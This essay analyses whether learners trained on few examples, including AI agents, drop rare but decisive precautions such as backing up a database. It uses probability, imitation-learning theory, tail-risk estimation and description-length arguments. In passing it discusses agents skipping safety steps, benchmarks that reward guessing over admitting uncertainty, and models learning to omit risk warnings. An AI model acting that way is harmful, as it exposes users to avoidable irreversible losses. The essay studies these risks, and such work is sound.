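# Do learners that need little data neglect rare but decisive precautions?

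## What the question means and how an answer could be measured

A precaution is a step that always takes a little time, effort or money and sometimes prevents a large loss. Surgeons count the sponges before they close a wound, and system administrators copy a database before they change it. Usually the step turns out to have been unnecessary. People and machines learn such steps from a limited number of examples, which may include few or no cases in which the precaution mattered. The question is whether learners that need few examples tend to drop the precaution, and whether training AI systems on fewer examples makes them less safe. Statisticians, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this question, often under other names.

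### The database example

Suppose an AI agent makes changes to databases, and in 1 task out of 200, nobody can undo the change. Copying the data first takes 1 minute. Skipping the copy in such a task leads to 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours) of repair work. An agent that never copies therefore saves 1 minute of copying per task but adds an average of 2,000 / 200 = 10 minutes of repairs.

The example has two versions. In the triggered version, the dangerous task has a visible warning sign, such as a command that deletes a table. The expert copies the data only when such a sign appears, so the copy is a triggered precaution. In the routine version, nothing distinguishes the dangerous task from the other 199, so the expert copies the data every time, as a routine precaution.

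| Rule | Possible in | Average cost per task | Average cost in the worst 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never copy | both versions | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Always copy | both versions | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Copy when the sign appears | triggered version | 0.005 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

The last column measures tail risk, the size of losses in the worst small fraction of cases. The average loss in that fraction is usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The agent that never copies loses 2,000 minutes on each of half of the worst 1 percent of its tasks and nothing on the other half, so its average is 1,000 minutes. It finishes 99.5 percent of its tasks without trouble, so a test that counts only successes would hardly reveal the problem.

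### Policies, demonstrations and priors

A policy is a learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Each rule in the table is a policy, as is a neural network that receives a screenshot and outputs a mouse click. A demonstration is a recorded example of an expert doing the task, which the learner is supposed to imitate. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) represent a robot demonstration as a sequence with one entry per moment (the camera image, the state of the robot's body, the action), plus one instruction for the whole task. Training then essentially reduces the average squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, and this average gives every moment the same weight, even one on which 2,000 minutes depend.

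Learning from outcomes works without an expert. The learner acts, and the rewards and losses that follow adjust its behaviour, as in reinforcement learning.

In the routine version, every demonstration includes the copy, so an imitator sees it even in a single recording. A learner from outcomes sees almost nothing but the minute each copy takes, because skipping it does no harm in 199 tasks out of 200. On average, the learner skips the copy 199 times without harm before the first loss, and until then all of its experience favours skipping.

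The triggered version is harder for the imitator. Only 1 demonstration in 200 includes the copy, so a random sample of 50 has no example of it about 78 percent of the time. A system that learns from outcomes also has to wait for a dangerous task, but the loss comes with a visible sign that the system can connect to it.

An imitator may omit a step even if it appears in every recording. Some newer systems imitate the purpose of a demonstration more than its movements. *Introducing S1*, published by the robotics company Skild AI in August 2026, describes a robot that watched a video of a person dropping an egg too early and making a mess. The robot did the same step with a controlled motion. The company says this happened because its model, S1, treats the video as a specification of the goal. That tendency helped here, but it could also remove a step that adds nothing visible to the result,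 such as making the backup copy in an ordinary database task.

Developers build most current systems by training a large model on broad data and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A learner's prior is the knowledge and assumptions it has before it trains on a set of examples, including what it gained from earlier training. When there are few examples, the prior determines most of what they leave open.

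*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with a strong prior built in by hand. The method, MT3, assumes that every task consists of moving the gripper into position and then handling the object. For a new object, it finds the most similar recorded one and replays the recorded handling. With three demonstrations per task, MT3 outperformed every other method in the comparison, including those given 50. It also learned 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each, in under 24 hours of demonstrator time. If a database agent replayed a single recording in this way, it would repeat a backup copy made before every task, but would omit one made only before irreversible tasks unless the recorded task was irreversible.

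A prior can also hold knowledge about danger. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns a household task from one video of a person. Before it moves, it samples several candidate movements and picks those with the lowest predicted risk. Separate networks predict different kinds of failure, such as collisions and lost grasps. The researchers trained these networks in simulation because a real robot would have had to go through the accidents to learn from them. Much of the robot's caution therefore came from simulation rather than from the video.

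### Why developers want fewer demonstrations

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and up to $120 for software engineers. If an engineer paid $120 an hour takes half an hour to demonstrate a database task, 200 demonstrations cost $12,000 and include, on average, one irreversible task. Rare cases are therefore the most expensive part of a dataset if developers wait for them to turn up by chance.

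The time needed to collect robot training data varies a lot. Skild AI estimates that a robust policy for a moderately complex task needs tens to hundreds of hours of data. At the low end, *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports short demonstrations that take about 48 seconds each, or 150 in two hours. Its method can also generate 2,000 artificial episodes in two and a half hours from about a minute of human time. However, these episodes all derive from one human demonstration, so their large number does not mean that the policy has met many different dangers.

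A small dataset is also safer in one respect, because people can check every example in it. Developers have found that choosing examples carefully can make up for having fewer of them. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language-model agent on 78 demonstrations of software and research work. The agent scored 73.5 percent on AgencyBench, a test of long multi-step tasks, and did better than models trained on 10,000 samples.

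Since mid-2026, ordinary users have been able to teach an agent a task with a single recording. The blog post *Record and Replay* (2026) reports that OpenAI added such a feature to its coding agent Codex on 18 June, and Sood's *Forget prompts* (2026) reports that Anthropic followed for Claude in July. The user performs the task once on screen, and the agent turns the recording into written instructions, called a "skill". OpenAI's *Record & Replay* recommends the feature for workflows with stable steps and advises users to add "decision points" to the skill afterwards. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* limits a recording to about 10 minutes and suggests that users talk while they work, for instance to explain why they skip a step. A triggered precaution is one such decision point. The recording will show it only if the recorded task happens to be a dangerous one. Otherwise, the user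 has to mention the precaution or the model has to know about it already.

A single recording also doesn't show which of its steps matter. In *Work2Skill*, Liao (2026) describes separating the rules of a workflow from the details of one task as a central difficulty in reusing screen recordings. A copy made in a single recording could be a rule or a detail. *UI-Mate* (2026) shows what developers hope to gain from demonstrations. On a set of game-development tasks, an agent with demonstrations in its prompt needed an average of 253 steps instead of 304, and its score rose from 76.8 to 81.2 percent, mainly because it made fewer exploratory detours. Making a copy is also an unneeded step in 199 out of 200 database tasks.

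### Three meanings of "data-efficient"

The word covers three situations, which have different consequences for precautions.

The number of examples a learner receives does not show how well it learns from them. *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026) trained small language-model agents on 404 demonstrations from a larger model. Two configurations then completed 72.4 percent of unseen tasks, while another completed 5.0 percent, and much of its output was text that the software could not read as an action.

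From here on, "data-efficient learner" means only a learner that reaches a given level of average performance with fewer examples than others need. S1, for example, completed 66 percent of the steps in an unseen task after one video of it. Skild AI estimates that a conventional robot model needed about 380 fine-tuning demonstrations to match that, though the conventional model reached 86 percent with 2,000. S1 needed little data for the new task because it had already trained on up to 100,000 hours of other data. *HOST* (2026) reports a similar result for another robot system, which learned new skills from one human video in 29 seconds on average and succeeded 62 percent of the time. A baseline with 50 robot demonstrations per task did worse.

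Finally, developers may train a learner on a small subset selected from a larger pool, partly because more data can hurt performance. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) found that adding every available demonstration from other tasks to the few for the target task can lower the success rate. When developers select the data, a dataset's size no longer indicates how many rare cases it contains. *LIMI* took 60 of its 78 tasks from working developers and researchers, and chose the other 18 from several thousand synthetic ones because they best matched the two intended fields of work. A curator could make ten of the 78 tasks irreversible ones, far more than chance would supply.

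Selecting demonstrations by measured success, by contrast, works against rare precautions. In *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), an agent consulted demonstrations while it worked, and the five that had helped success most beat the full pool of 20 by 7 percentage points over two runs. Each condition in a run covered 280 episodes. If 1 in 200 episodes had been irreversible, each condition would have included only one or two, so a demonstration of the precaution would have earned almost no credit for it.

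### Three effects and the comparisons that would show them

The missing-case effect is neglect of a precaution because the small sample contained few or no cases that called for it. An experimenter can test for it by training the same learner on two datasets of equal size, one of which has some ordinary demonstrations replaced with demonstrations of irreversible tasks. If the neglect disappears with that dataset, the missing cases were the cause. The effect does not apply to an imitator in the routine version, since every demonstration includes the copy.

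The simplicity effect is neglect that remains even when the sample includes irreversible tasks, because the learner prefers a policy without exceptions. In the triggered version, "never copy" agrees with the expert in 199 tasks out of 200 and is shorter than the correct rule. To measure the effect, the experimenter keeps the irreversible tasks in the data and varies how strongly the training method favours simple policies. The experimenter must also check that the learner can recognise the warning sign, since otherwise poor perception would be mistaken for a preference for simplicity. Such a preference need not lead to danger, because "always copy" has no exceptions either and adds only a minute per task.

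The efficiency effect occurs when, given the same data, the more data-efficient of two learners neglects rare but decisive precautions more. It is the hardest of the three effects to test. The two learners must have equal data, or the missing-case effect could explain the difference. They must also have equal average performance on ordinary tasks, or one may just be the worse learner overall. These conditions are hard to meet together because the more data-efficient learner by definition performs better on the same data, at least for a while.

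Learning curves can get around this. If one learner improves early and then levels off while the other catches up, both conditions hold at the dataset size where the curves meet. In the robot experiments of Dreczkowski and colleagues, the methods with built-in task structure improved quickly up to 10 demonstrations per task and levelled off near 50, while the conventional method was still catching up. The team expected it to overtake them with enough data, but the experiment ended before it did.

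Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, came closer to the required comparison, although they studied unfamiliar text and not precautions. They took language models that scored equally well on text like their training data but had learned from different amounts of it, and compared them on text from other sources. Larger models needed fewer examples in all three kinds of task, but had a higher average score on unfamiliar text in only one, judging whether a review is positive. In one case, larger models trained on single sentences from film reviews did worse on full-length reviews than smaller models that were equally accurate on the single sentences.

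One of their comparisons also happens to meet both conditions. Fine-tuning with natural-language prompts needed less data than standard fine-tuning at first, but the advantage was gone by about 130 examples for reviews and about 1,000 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond those points, the two methods had equal data and equal average scores, and they did about equally well on unfamiliar text. This is mild evidence against a general efficiency effect. However, the models were small by today's standards, and the test used unfamiliar text, whereas a database agent can encounter its one irreversible task among entirely familiar ones.

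The test set needs many dangerous tasks, whichever effect is at issue. With a hundred irreversible tasks, we can measure how often the agent copies when it should. We can then use a hundred ordinary tasks to check whether it has just started to copy everything.

### Yardsticks for underweighting

Underweighting an event means acting as if it were less probable than it is, as people often do with rare losses they know only from experience. In the routine version, copying saves time on average if the probability p of an irreversible task satisfies p × 2,000 > 1, or p above 1 in 2,000. The true probability is ten times that, or 1 in 200, so an agent that tries to save time but still skips the copy is acting as if the risk were less than a tenth of its real size.

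The true probability is the most obvious standard, and the right one for judging how safe the agent is. It is less fair as a test of reasoning, because a learner may have drawn a misleading sample. A fairer test compares the learner with an ideal reasoner who has the same sample. If this reasoner starts by treating every accident rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely and then sees 50 harmless tasks, the standard formula, (losses + 1) / (tasks + 2), puts the probability of a loss in the next task at 1/52, or about 2 percent, and the reasoner makes the copy. Another reasoner, whose earlier experience strongly suggests a rate near 1 in 10,000, can see the same 50 tasks and skip the copy without making a logical error. Anyone who compares a learner with an ideal reasoner therefore has to state which prior that reasoner starts from.

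The remaining comparison is with the same learner given more data, which requires no assumption about an ideal prior. If an agent skips the copy after 50 tasks but makes it after 5,000, it had too few examples at 50. About 25 of the 5,000 tasks would be irreversible, so if the agent still skipped the copy after encountering them, the cause would be something other than a lack of examples.

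## What small samples reveal about rare events

An agent that has seen 50 tasks may have learned less about danger than one that has seen 5,000 because none of its 50 tasks was dangerous. The chance of seeing no dangerous tasks depends only on the sample size and the rarity of the danger, so it is the same for efficient and inefficient learners that see the same number of tasks. A learner's behavior after such a sample depends largely on its prior assumptions.

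### The chance of seeing no dangerous task

If a share p of tasks is dangerous, n randomly chosen tasks are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 1/200, a sample of 50 tasks has a 78 percent chance of containing no dangerous ones. A sample of 200 contains one dangerous task on average, but 37 percent of such samples contain none and about a quarter contain two or more. A developer needs at least 598 examples to bring the chance of missing the danger below 5 percent.

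The formula assumes that the examples are independent random draws. Real demonstrations often come in batches, for instance from one engineer working on one project. If that project never involves deleting data, five hundred demonstrations from it are no more likely to include the precaution than one.

Developers usually don't know the accident rate p, but they can estimate an upper limit for it from n harmless tasks in a row. They find the p at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives 3/n as the upper limit on the accident rate, with 95 percent confidence, after n trials without an accident. After 50 harmless database tasks the limit is 6 percent, which is 12 times the true rate. The routine copy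 is worthwhile at any rate above 1 in 2,000, so a developer would need about 6,000 harmless tasks to conclude from experience alone that it isn't.

Data efficiency matters here because it lets developers stop collecting data earlier. Skild AI estimated that a conventional robot model needed about 380 demonstrations to match what S1 did after one video. A random sample of 380 demonstrations has a 15 percent chance of missing a case that occurs once in every 200, while a single demonstration has a 99.5 percent chance of missing it. If both models had received the same 380 demonstrations, the chance of missing the case would have been the same for both.

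### Learners that trust the observed accident rate

In the routine version, suppose a learner does 50 tasks without copying and uses the share of accidents among them as its estimate of the risk. From then on, it copies only if the estimate is above 1 in 2,000. One accident in 50 tasks gives an estimate of 2 percent, so the learner copies if it has had any accident at all. The 78 percent of learners that have had no accident skip the copy.

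Out of 1,000 such learners, about 778 estimate the risk at zero, 196 at 2 percent and 26 at 4 percent or more. More than three quarters of the learners therefore underestimate the risk, but the average estimate is 0.5 percent, the true rate, because a few large overestimates balance the many small underestimates. A learner that saw one accident estimates the risk at four times the true rate.

These errors cancel out in the average estimate but not in the decisions. A learner that puts the risk at 2 percent makes the same copy as one that puts it at 0.5 percent, so its overestimate prevents no additional losses. The 1,000 learners lose an average of about 8 minutes per task. If all of them always copied, they would lose 1 minute.

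The imbalance shrinks as samples grow. More than half of learners see no accident in samples of fewer than 139 tasks, and people often decide after far fewer observations. At 200 tasks, 37 percent of learners still underestimate the risk, 37 percent get it exactly right and 26 percent overestimate it.

### How the prior changes the decision

A learner doesn't have to treat the observed rate as the true one. The ideal reasoner's estimate of 1/52 came from Laplace's rule of succession, which works as if the reasoner had seen one accident and one harmless task before starting. That estimate is almost 40 times the break-even rate, so the reasoner kept the precaution after 50 harmless tasks.

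Other priors use different imaginary observations. If a learner starts with *a* accidents and *b* harmless tasks, all imaginary, its estimate is (*a* + accidents) / (*a* + *b* + tasks). Statisticians call this prior Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* don't have to be whole numbers. Laplace's rule uses Beta(1, 1). With Beta(0.01, 1), the estimate after 50 harmless tasks is 0.01 / 51.01, or about 0.0002. That is less than half the break-even rate, so this learner drops the copy.

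Before it has seen any task, the second learner expects an accident rate of about 1 percent, twice the true rate. However, it assigns a 93 percent probability to rates below 1 in 2,000, and most of the remaining probability to rates higher than the true one. A short run of harmless tasks makes the high rates implausible, and after 19 of them the learner no longer judges the copy worth a minute. A learner that uses Laplace's rule would need 1,999 harmless tasks in a row to reach the same conclusion. At the true rate, about 4 learners in 100,000 would have a run that long.

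If the 50 tasks include one accident, the two learners estimate the accident rate at 3.8 and 2.0 percent, and both copy the precaution. When the sample contains no accident, as is usual at this size, the prior determines whether a learner copies it.

Data-efficient learners often need few examples because their priors are strong. A language model that has read many accounts of lost databases may make a backup copy without ever having seen a demonstration, while a learner that favors policies with short descriptions may start from "never make backups". Small samples therefore predict neglect only when the prior also treats rare dangers as negligible.

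### Dangers of many kinds

The example so far has had only one kind of dangerous task. Suppose instead that there are 100 kinds of irreversible command, each occurring in 1 task out of 20,000, so that the total is still 1 in 200. A set of 598 demonstrations will almost certainly include an irreversible task, but on average about 97 percent of the danger will come from kinds that the set lacks. With 20,000 demonstrations, that share is still 37 percent. A learner that has seen someone copy a table before deleting it therefore has to work out that it should also copy a disk before overwriting it.

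The missing mass of a learner's sample is the chance that the next case will be of a kind not in the sample. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated it by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of examples. If 12 kinds of situation appear once each in 200 demonstrations, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 12/200, or 6 percent.

A kind with probability q appears exactly once in n draws with probability n × q × (1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n leaves q × (1 − q)^(n−1), which is also the chance that n − 1 draws miss this kind and the next draw produces it. Adding up all kinds shows why the estimate works, since its value from n examples equals, on average, the missing mass of a sample with n − 1. The small difference between that and the missing mass of a sample with n is one way to see the bias that *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More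 Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) discusses.

The estimate is useful only when there are many kinds. If irreversible tasks are the only rare kind, a sample of 50 without one gives an estimate of zero, although the missing mass is 0.5 percent. A sample with exactly one gives 2 percent, although nothing is missing. The method is wrong in both cases, even though it is almost exactly right on average. Developers also have to decide what counts as a kind. If they treat every screenshot as unique, all examples are singletons and the estimate is 100 percent. The missing situations may also be mostly harmless.

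A single example may also be too little to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a machine-learning system has seen fewer than a chosen number of times. Developers can use the result to decide when the system should decline to act.

### How unseen states limit imitation

Missing mass also limits how well a learner can imitate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied a learner that receives N demonstrations, each H steps long, in a world with S states. The learner can earn up to one point per step but never sees its score. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state at the same step, the learner can copy every action it has seen, so it makes mistakes only in states that the demonstrations didn't reach at that step.

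A state with probability q is absent from N demonstrations and then comes up in use with probability q × (1 − q)^N. This product is largest when q = 1/(N + 1), because more common states usually appear in the demonstrations and rarer ones seldom come up later. With 200 demonstrations, that is 1 in 201, almost exactly the frequency of the irreversible database tasks. The team proved that, across all S states, the average chance of being in an unseen state at a given step is at most 4/9 × S/N.

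They also proved that no imitation method can do much better in the worst case. In their constructed world, most states have probability 1/(N + 1), and a single wrong action leads to a dead end where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the task. Any learner then scores below the expert by at least a constant times S × H²/N points on average, up to the maximum of H. H is squared because the learner has H chances to make its first mistake and can lose up to H points after it.

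Asking the expert for advice during practice doesn't improve this worst case. A learner has to reach a rare state before it can ask about it, and it gets there most reliably by doing what the expert would have done. Knowing in advance how every action changes the state reduces the lower bound to S × H/N, but not to zero, because a learner that starts in an unseen state still doesn't know which action earns points there. A later proof, in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), uses worlds in which the learner moves to a particular state with probability 1/N per step, whichever action it takes.

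Rajaraman and colleagues treat the states as unrelated, so a demonstration in one state provides no information about another, whereas real learners generalize across states. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allowed for this by assuming that the expert's policy is one of a known set of M candidates. They analyzed ordinary imitation in which the training penalty grows as the learner gives the expert's action a lower probability. If the expert's choices involve no randomness, then with probability 1 − δ the learner falls short of the expert by at most 8R × ln(2M/δ)/n, where R is the range of possible total scores and n is the number of demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the length of the task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse.

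The shortfall still depends on n, however. The same paper proves that for any imitation method, including one that can question the expert, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which the average shortfall is at least a constant times H/n. The database example helps show why. "Never copy" and "copy when the sign appears" agree in every demonstration without a warning sign. If the sign has probability 1/n, about 37 percent of datasets of size n lack it, and nothing in those datasets distinguishes the two policies.

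The larger the possible loss, the more demonstrations a guarantee requires. If no warning sign has appeared in n demonstrations, the rule of three puts its probability at no more than about 3/n, so an agent that never copies loses at most about 3/n × 2,000 = 6,000/n minutes per task on average. Keeping this loss below 1 minute takes about 6,000 demonstrations. The general formula from Foster and colleagues, with two candidate policies and 95 percent confidence, gives about 70,000 because it has to cover many more situations and therefore uses larger constants. In both calculations, a loss ten times as large requires ten times as many demonstrations.

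The lower bounds have limited bearing on precautions because they apply to a learner with no reason to consider one action safer than another in an unseen state. A database agent may know that copying takes a minute and does no harm, so it could copy in every situation it doesn't recognize. If 6 percent of tasks are of unseen kinds, this adds an average of 0.06 minutes per task. But the agent must notice that a situation is new, which can be hard, and the strategy can't help in the routine version, where dangerous tasks look like all the others.

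### Facts that a language model has seen once

Language models face a similar limit with facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If the training data don't contain someone's birthday, a model that gives a date anyway has about a 1-in-365 chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on such errors from the Good–Turing estimate. The bound applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text, and assumes they are calibrated, meaning roughly that their probabilities match how often things occur. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, such a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

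The full theorem subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is about 1.5 percentage points with 100 million examples and 90 points with 10,000, so the bound is almost uninformative for a small fine-tuning dataset. An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not account for questions or the answer "I don't know".

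A model that says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday makes no errors on them, although it no longer matches the statistics of its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only improve the score. Saying "I don't know" here resembles making the backup copy, because it has a small drawback and a test that counts only successes doesn't reward it.

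The comparison between birthdays and irreversible commands has limits. Knowing a hundred people's birthdays doesn't help anyone guess the next person's, but many irreversible commands delete or overwrite something, so a learner with suitable prior knowledge can recognize a new one.

### Why small samples understate tail risk

Developers who worry about rare disasters can train or test an agent on its CVaR, the average loss in the worst small fraction of cases, instead of its average loss. But CVaR estimated from a small sample tends to be too low on average, unlike the estimated accident rate, which is right on average.

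Sample estimates of CVaR are too low on average because of how CVaR is calculated. For the worst 1 percent of tasks, each threshold t gives a result: t plus 100 times the average amount by which losses exceed t, counting smaller losses as zero. CVaR is the lowest result that any threshold gives. A sample estimate uses sample averages and picks the threshold that gives the lowest result for that sample. For any fixed threshold, the sample result is right on average, but picking the lowest result each time pulls the estimate down.

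For an agent that never copies, the true figure is 1,000 minutes. The table gives the average estimate over many random samples.

| Tasks in the sample | Samples without an accident | Average estimate of the loss in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 443 minutes |
| 100 | 61% | 788 minutes |
| 200 | 37% | 897 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 996 minutes |

With 50 tasks, the worst 1 percent is half a task, so each estimate is the largest loss in the sample. That loss is either 0 or 2,000 minutes, and neither is close to the truth. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) cites a 2018 result by Pitera and Schmidt that estimates of this type can understate financial risk.

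In their own paper, Besbes and Rieger study a further difficulty, which arises when the sample also determines the policy. Suppose a company trains many database agents, each on its own 50 tasks, and each agent then copies only if it has had an accident. For the worst 0.1 percent of tasks, an agent that never copies has a CVaR of 2,000 minutes and one that always copies has a CVaR of 1 minute. The average of the agents' CVaRs is about 1,557 minutes. But if the company pools the agents' tasks, every task in the worst 0.1 percent comes from an agent that doesn't copy, and the CVaR is 2,000 minutes. Besbes and Rieger call this difference, here about 443 minutes, the sample-risk premium. Its size depends on the chosen fraction, and for the worst 1 percent in this example it is less than a minute.

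In the paper's examples, the premium made up roughly 74 to 97 percent of the gap between a learned policy and the best possible one. In one example, a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. When the number of past observations rose from 110 to 1,630, the part of the gap due to poorly chosen orders fell by about 94 percent, while the premium fell by only about 65 percent. More data therefore improved the typical order much faster than it reduced the risk from the luck of the sample.

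### A hedging experiment with large samples

In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) tested how sample size affects a policy trained to limit rare losses. The policy protects the seller of an option, a contract that lets the buyer purchase a share for 140 dollars after 63 trading days. The share starts at 100 dollars, so the seller usually pays nothing. But in about 2.5 percent of the simulated price histories, the price jumps, usually upward, and the seller may owe a lot. Each day, a neural network chooses how many shares the seller should hold. It is trained to minimize the average loss in the worst 0.1 percent of cases.

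The researchers trained networks on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 simulated price histories. The sample size made little difference to how the networks performed on 100,000 new histories drawn in the ordinary way. The researchers also tested the networks on 3,000 extreme histories, taken from the 0.1 percent in which the seller owed the most. Larger samples did not steadily improve performance on these histories either.

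Even the smallest sample, 50,000 histories, contained many rare cases. Its worst 0.1 percent is 50 histories, and about 1,200 histories contained a price jump. A comparable sample of database tasks would have 10,000 tasks, about 50 of them irreversible. The experiment shows that eight times as many examples may add little once a sample has dozens of rare cases. It does not test whether a sample with only one rare case, or none, is enough.

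An assumption about the shape of the tail did make a difference. Some networks learned directly from the worst 0.1 percent of the simulated losses. For others, the researchers fitted a standard curve for extreme values to a broader group of large losses to estimate the far tail. In the main comparison, both types had the same average result on ordinary histories. On extreme histories, using the curve reduced the average loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114.27 to 84.36. The advantage persisted at all four sample sizes.

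The fitted curve works like a prior because it lets a learner use moderately large losses to learn about very large ones. A hedging policy produces losses of every size, so the learner has data to extrapolate from. The database agent in the example loses either nothing or 2,000 minutes, so it would need to learn from other warnings, such as a record of deletions that someone reversed just in time.

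## Why a learner may prefer a policy without exceptions

A database agent can learn the simple policy of never copying data even when its training data includes irreversible tasks. A learner that weighs the length of a policy against its fit to the examples will keep that policy until the exception has come up often enough to justify a longer one. The minimum description length principle, which the computer scientist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, estimates when that happens.

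### Counting bits

Suppose an engineer wants to send a colleague the expert's actions in a set of demonstrations. The colleague already has the tasks, so the engineer sends a policy and any corrections needed to reconstruct the expert's actions from it. A learner that follows the principle picks the policy that makes the whole message shortest.

The corrections are short if the policy predicts the expert well. When a policy gives an action probability q, an efficient code uses −log₂ q bits for it. An action with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/32 takes 5, and one with probability 1 takes none.

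Describing the policy also takes bits. Thirty bits can pick out one of about a billion rules, for example if each rule pairs one of a million conditions (20 bits) with one of a thousand responses (10 bits). "If the command deletes a table, copy the data first" could be one of these. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer, so a code that gives backup copies a short description has fewer short descriptions left for other rules. In this sense the code is a prior, and a description of L bits corresponds to a prior probability of 2^−L.

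Penalizing longer policies protects a learner from coincidences. Suppose an expert opens a log file in about half of the tasks, for no particular reason. A condition that is true in a random half of the tasks has a 1 in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of matching the expert's choice in all 20 demonstrations. If the learner considers a million such conditions, on average one will match perfectly. Stating that condition takes 20 bits and saves 1 bit in describing each of the expert's choices, so after 20 demonstrations the learner gains nothing by adopting it.

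### When an exception pays for itself

If an exception takes B bits to state and saves s bits each time it applies, the savings equal the B bits after B/s occurrences. If it applies in a share p of the demonstrations, the learner needs about B/(s × p) demonstrations to reach that point.

In the triggered version, suppose a warning sign appears in 1 task out of 200, and the exception takes 30 bits and saves 5 each time the sign appears. The learner then needs six appearances to make up the 30 bits, or about 1,200 demonstrations. The Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. The prior odds against the exception are about a billion to one (2^30), and each appearance multiplies the odds in its favor by 32, so six appearances make the odds about even.

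The saving of 5 bits assumes that the simpler policy gives the copy a probability of 1/32 when the sign appears. If the policy instead gave the copy a probability of 1/200 in every task, matching the overall rate, it would need 7.6 bits for each copy and another 1.4 bits for the 199 tasks without one. The exception would then save about 9 bits per occurrence, lowering the threshold to about 660 demonstrations. In both cases, the threshold doubles if the warning sign is half as common.

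The number of irreversible tasks in a sample also depends on chance. Only about 55 percent of random samples of 1,200 demonstrations contain six or more, and a developer needs about 2,100 demonstrations to raise that to 95 percent. With 598 demonstrations, 95 percent of samples contain at least one irreversible task, but only about 8 percent contain six or more. In the 87 percent that contain one to five, the learner has seen the precaution but leaves it out because of the simplicity effect.

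An imitator in the routine version hardly has this problem. The copy occurs in every demonstration and needs no condition, so stating it takes only the 10 bits for the response. Each demonstration saves 5 bits, so two demonstrations offset those 10.

### Two sources of data efficiency

A strong general preference for short policies can make a learner data-efficient, because the learner needs fewer examples to rule out coincidences. But the same preference also makes it harder to learn exceptions. If the learner counts every bit of the policy double, the 30-bit exception counts as 60 bits, and it must occur twice as many times before its benefit outweighs its added length.

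Relevant prior knowledge can also make a learner data-efficient, but it makes the precaution easier to learn. If a learner already knows 32 precautions and when each applies, it needs only 5 bits to pick one. A single occurrence is then enough to offset those 5 bits.

| Learner | Cost of the exception | Occurrences needed | Average demonstrations needed | Demonstrations for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
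| Counts the policy's bits double | 60 bits | 12 | 2,400 | about 3,600 |
| Original example | 30 bits | 6 | 1,200 | about 2,100 |
| Already knows the precaution | 5 bits | 1 | 200 | 598 |

The theory therefore predicts that more efficient learners will neglect the precaution more if their efficiency comes from a general preference for simplicity, but less if it comes from relevant knowledge. Most current systems probably have some of both, so the net effect has to be measured.

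*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difference between eliciting an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. In one of the paper's toy models, a single example can rule out all but one of m candidate rules. With 32 candidates, that removes 5 bits of uncertainty about which rule is right.

Experiments also suggest that a small change can bring out an existing ability. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, or 208 bits, that adjusted a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The model then solved 91 percent of a set of math word problems. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the starting score is 76 percent in the paper's text but 88 percent in one of its tables.

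When the model imitated worked solutions instead of learning from rewards, training the same 13 numbers brought it to only 83 percent, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. The team thinks this is because an imitator has to store irrelevant details of the solutions along with the useful parts. A database agent that learns by imitation may therefore need more than 5 bits to start using a precaution it has already learned.

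Prior knowledge can also make careless habits easier to learn. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that when training changed few parameters, models that already omitted risk warnings in some contexts learned more readily than other models to omit them in general.

### How well the theory predicts neural networks

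Neural networks don't write out their policies, so the calculation may not apply to them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each digit also had a color that often indicated the answer and was easier to learn than the shape. Like the database agent, a network could use a simple rule that was usually right or a more complex one that was right more often.

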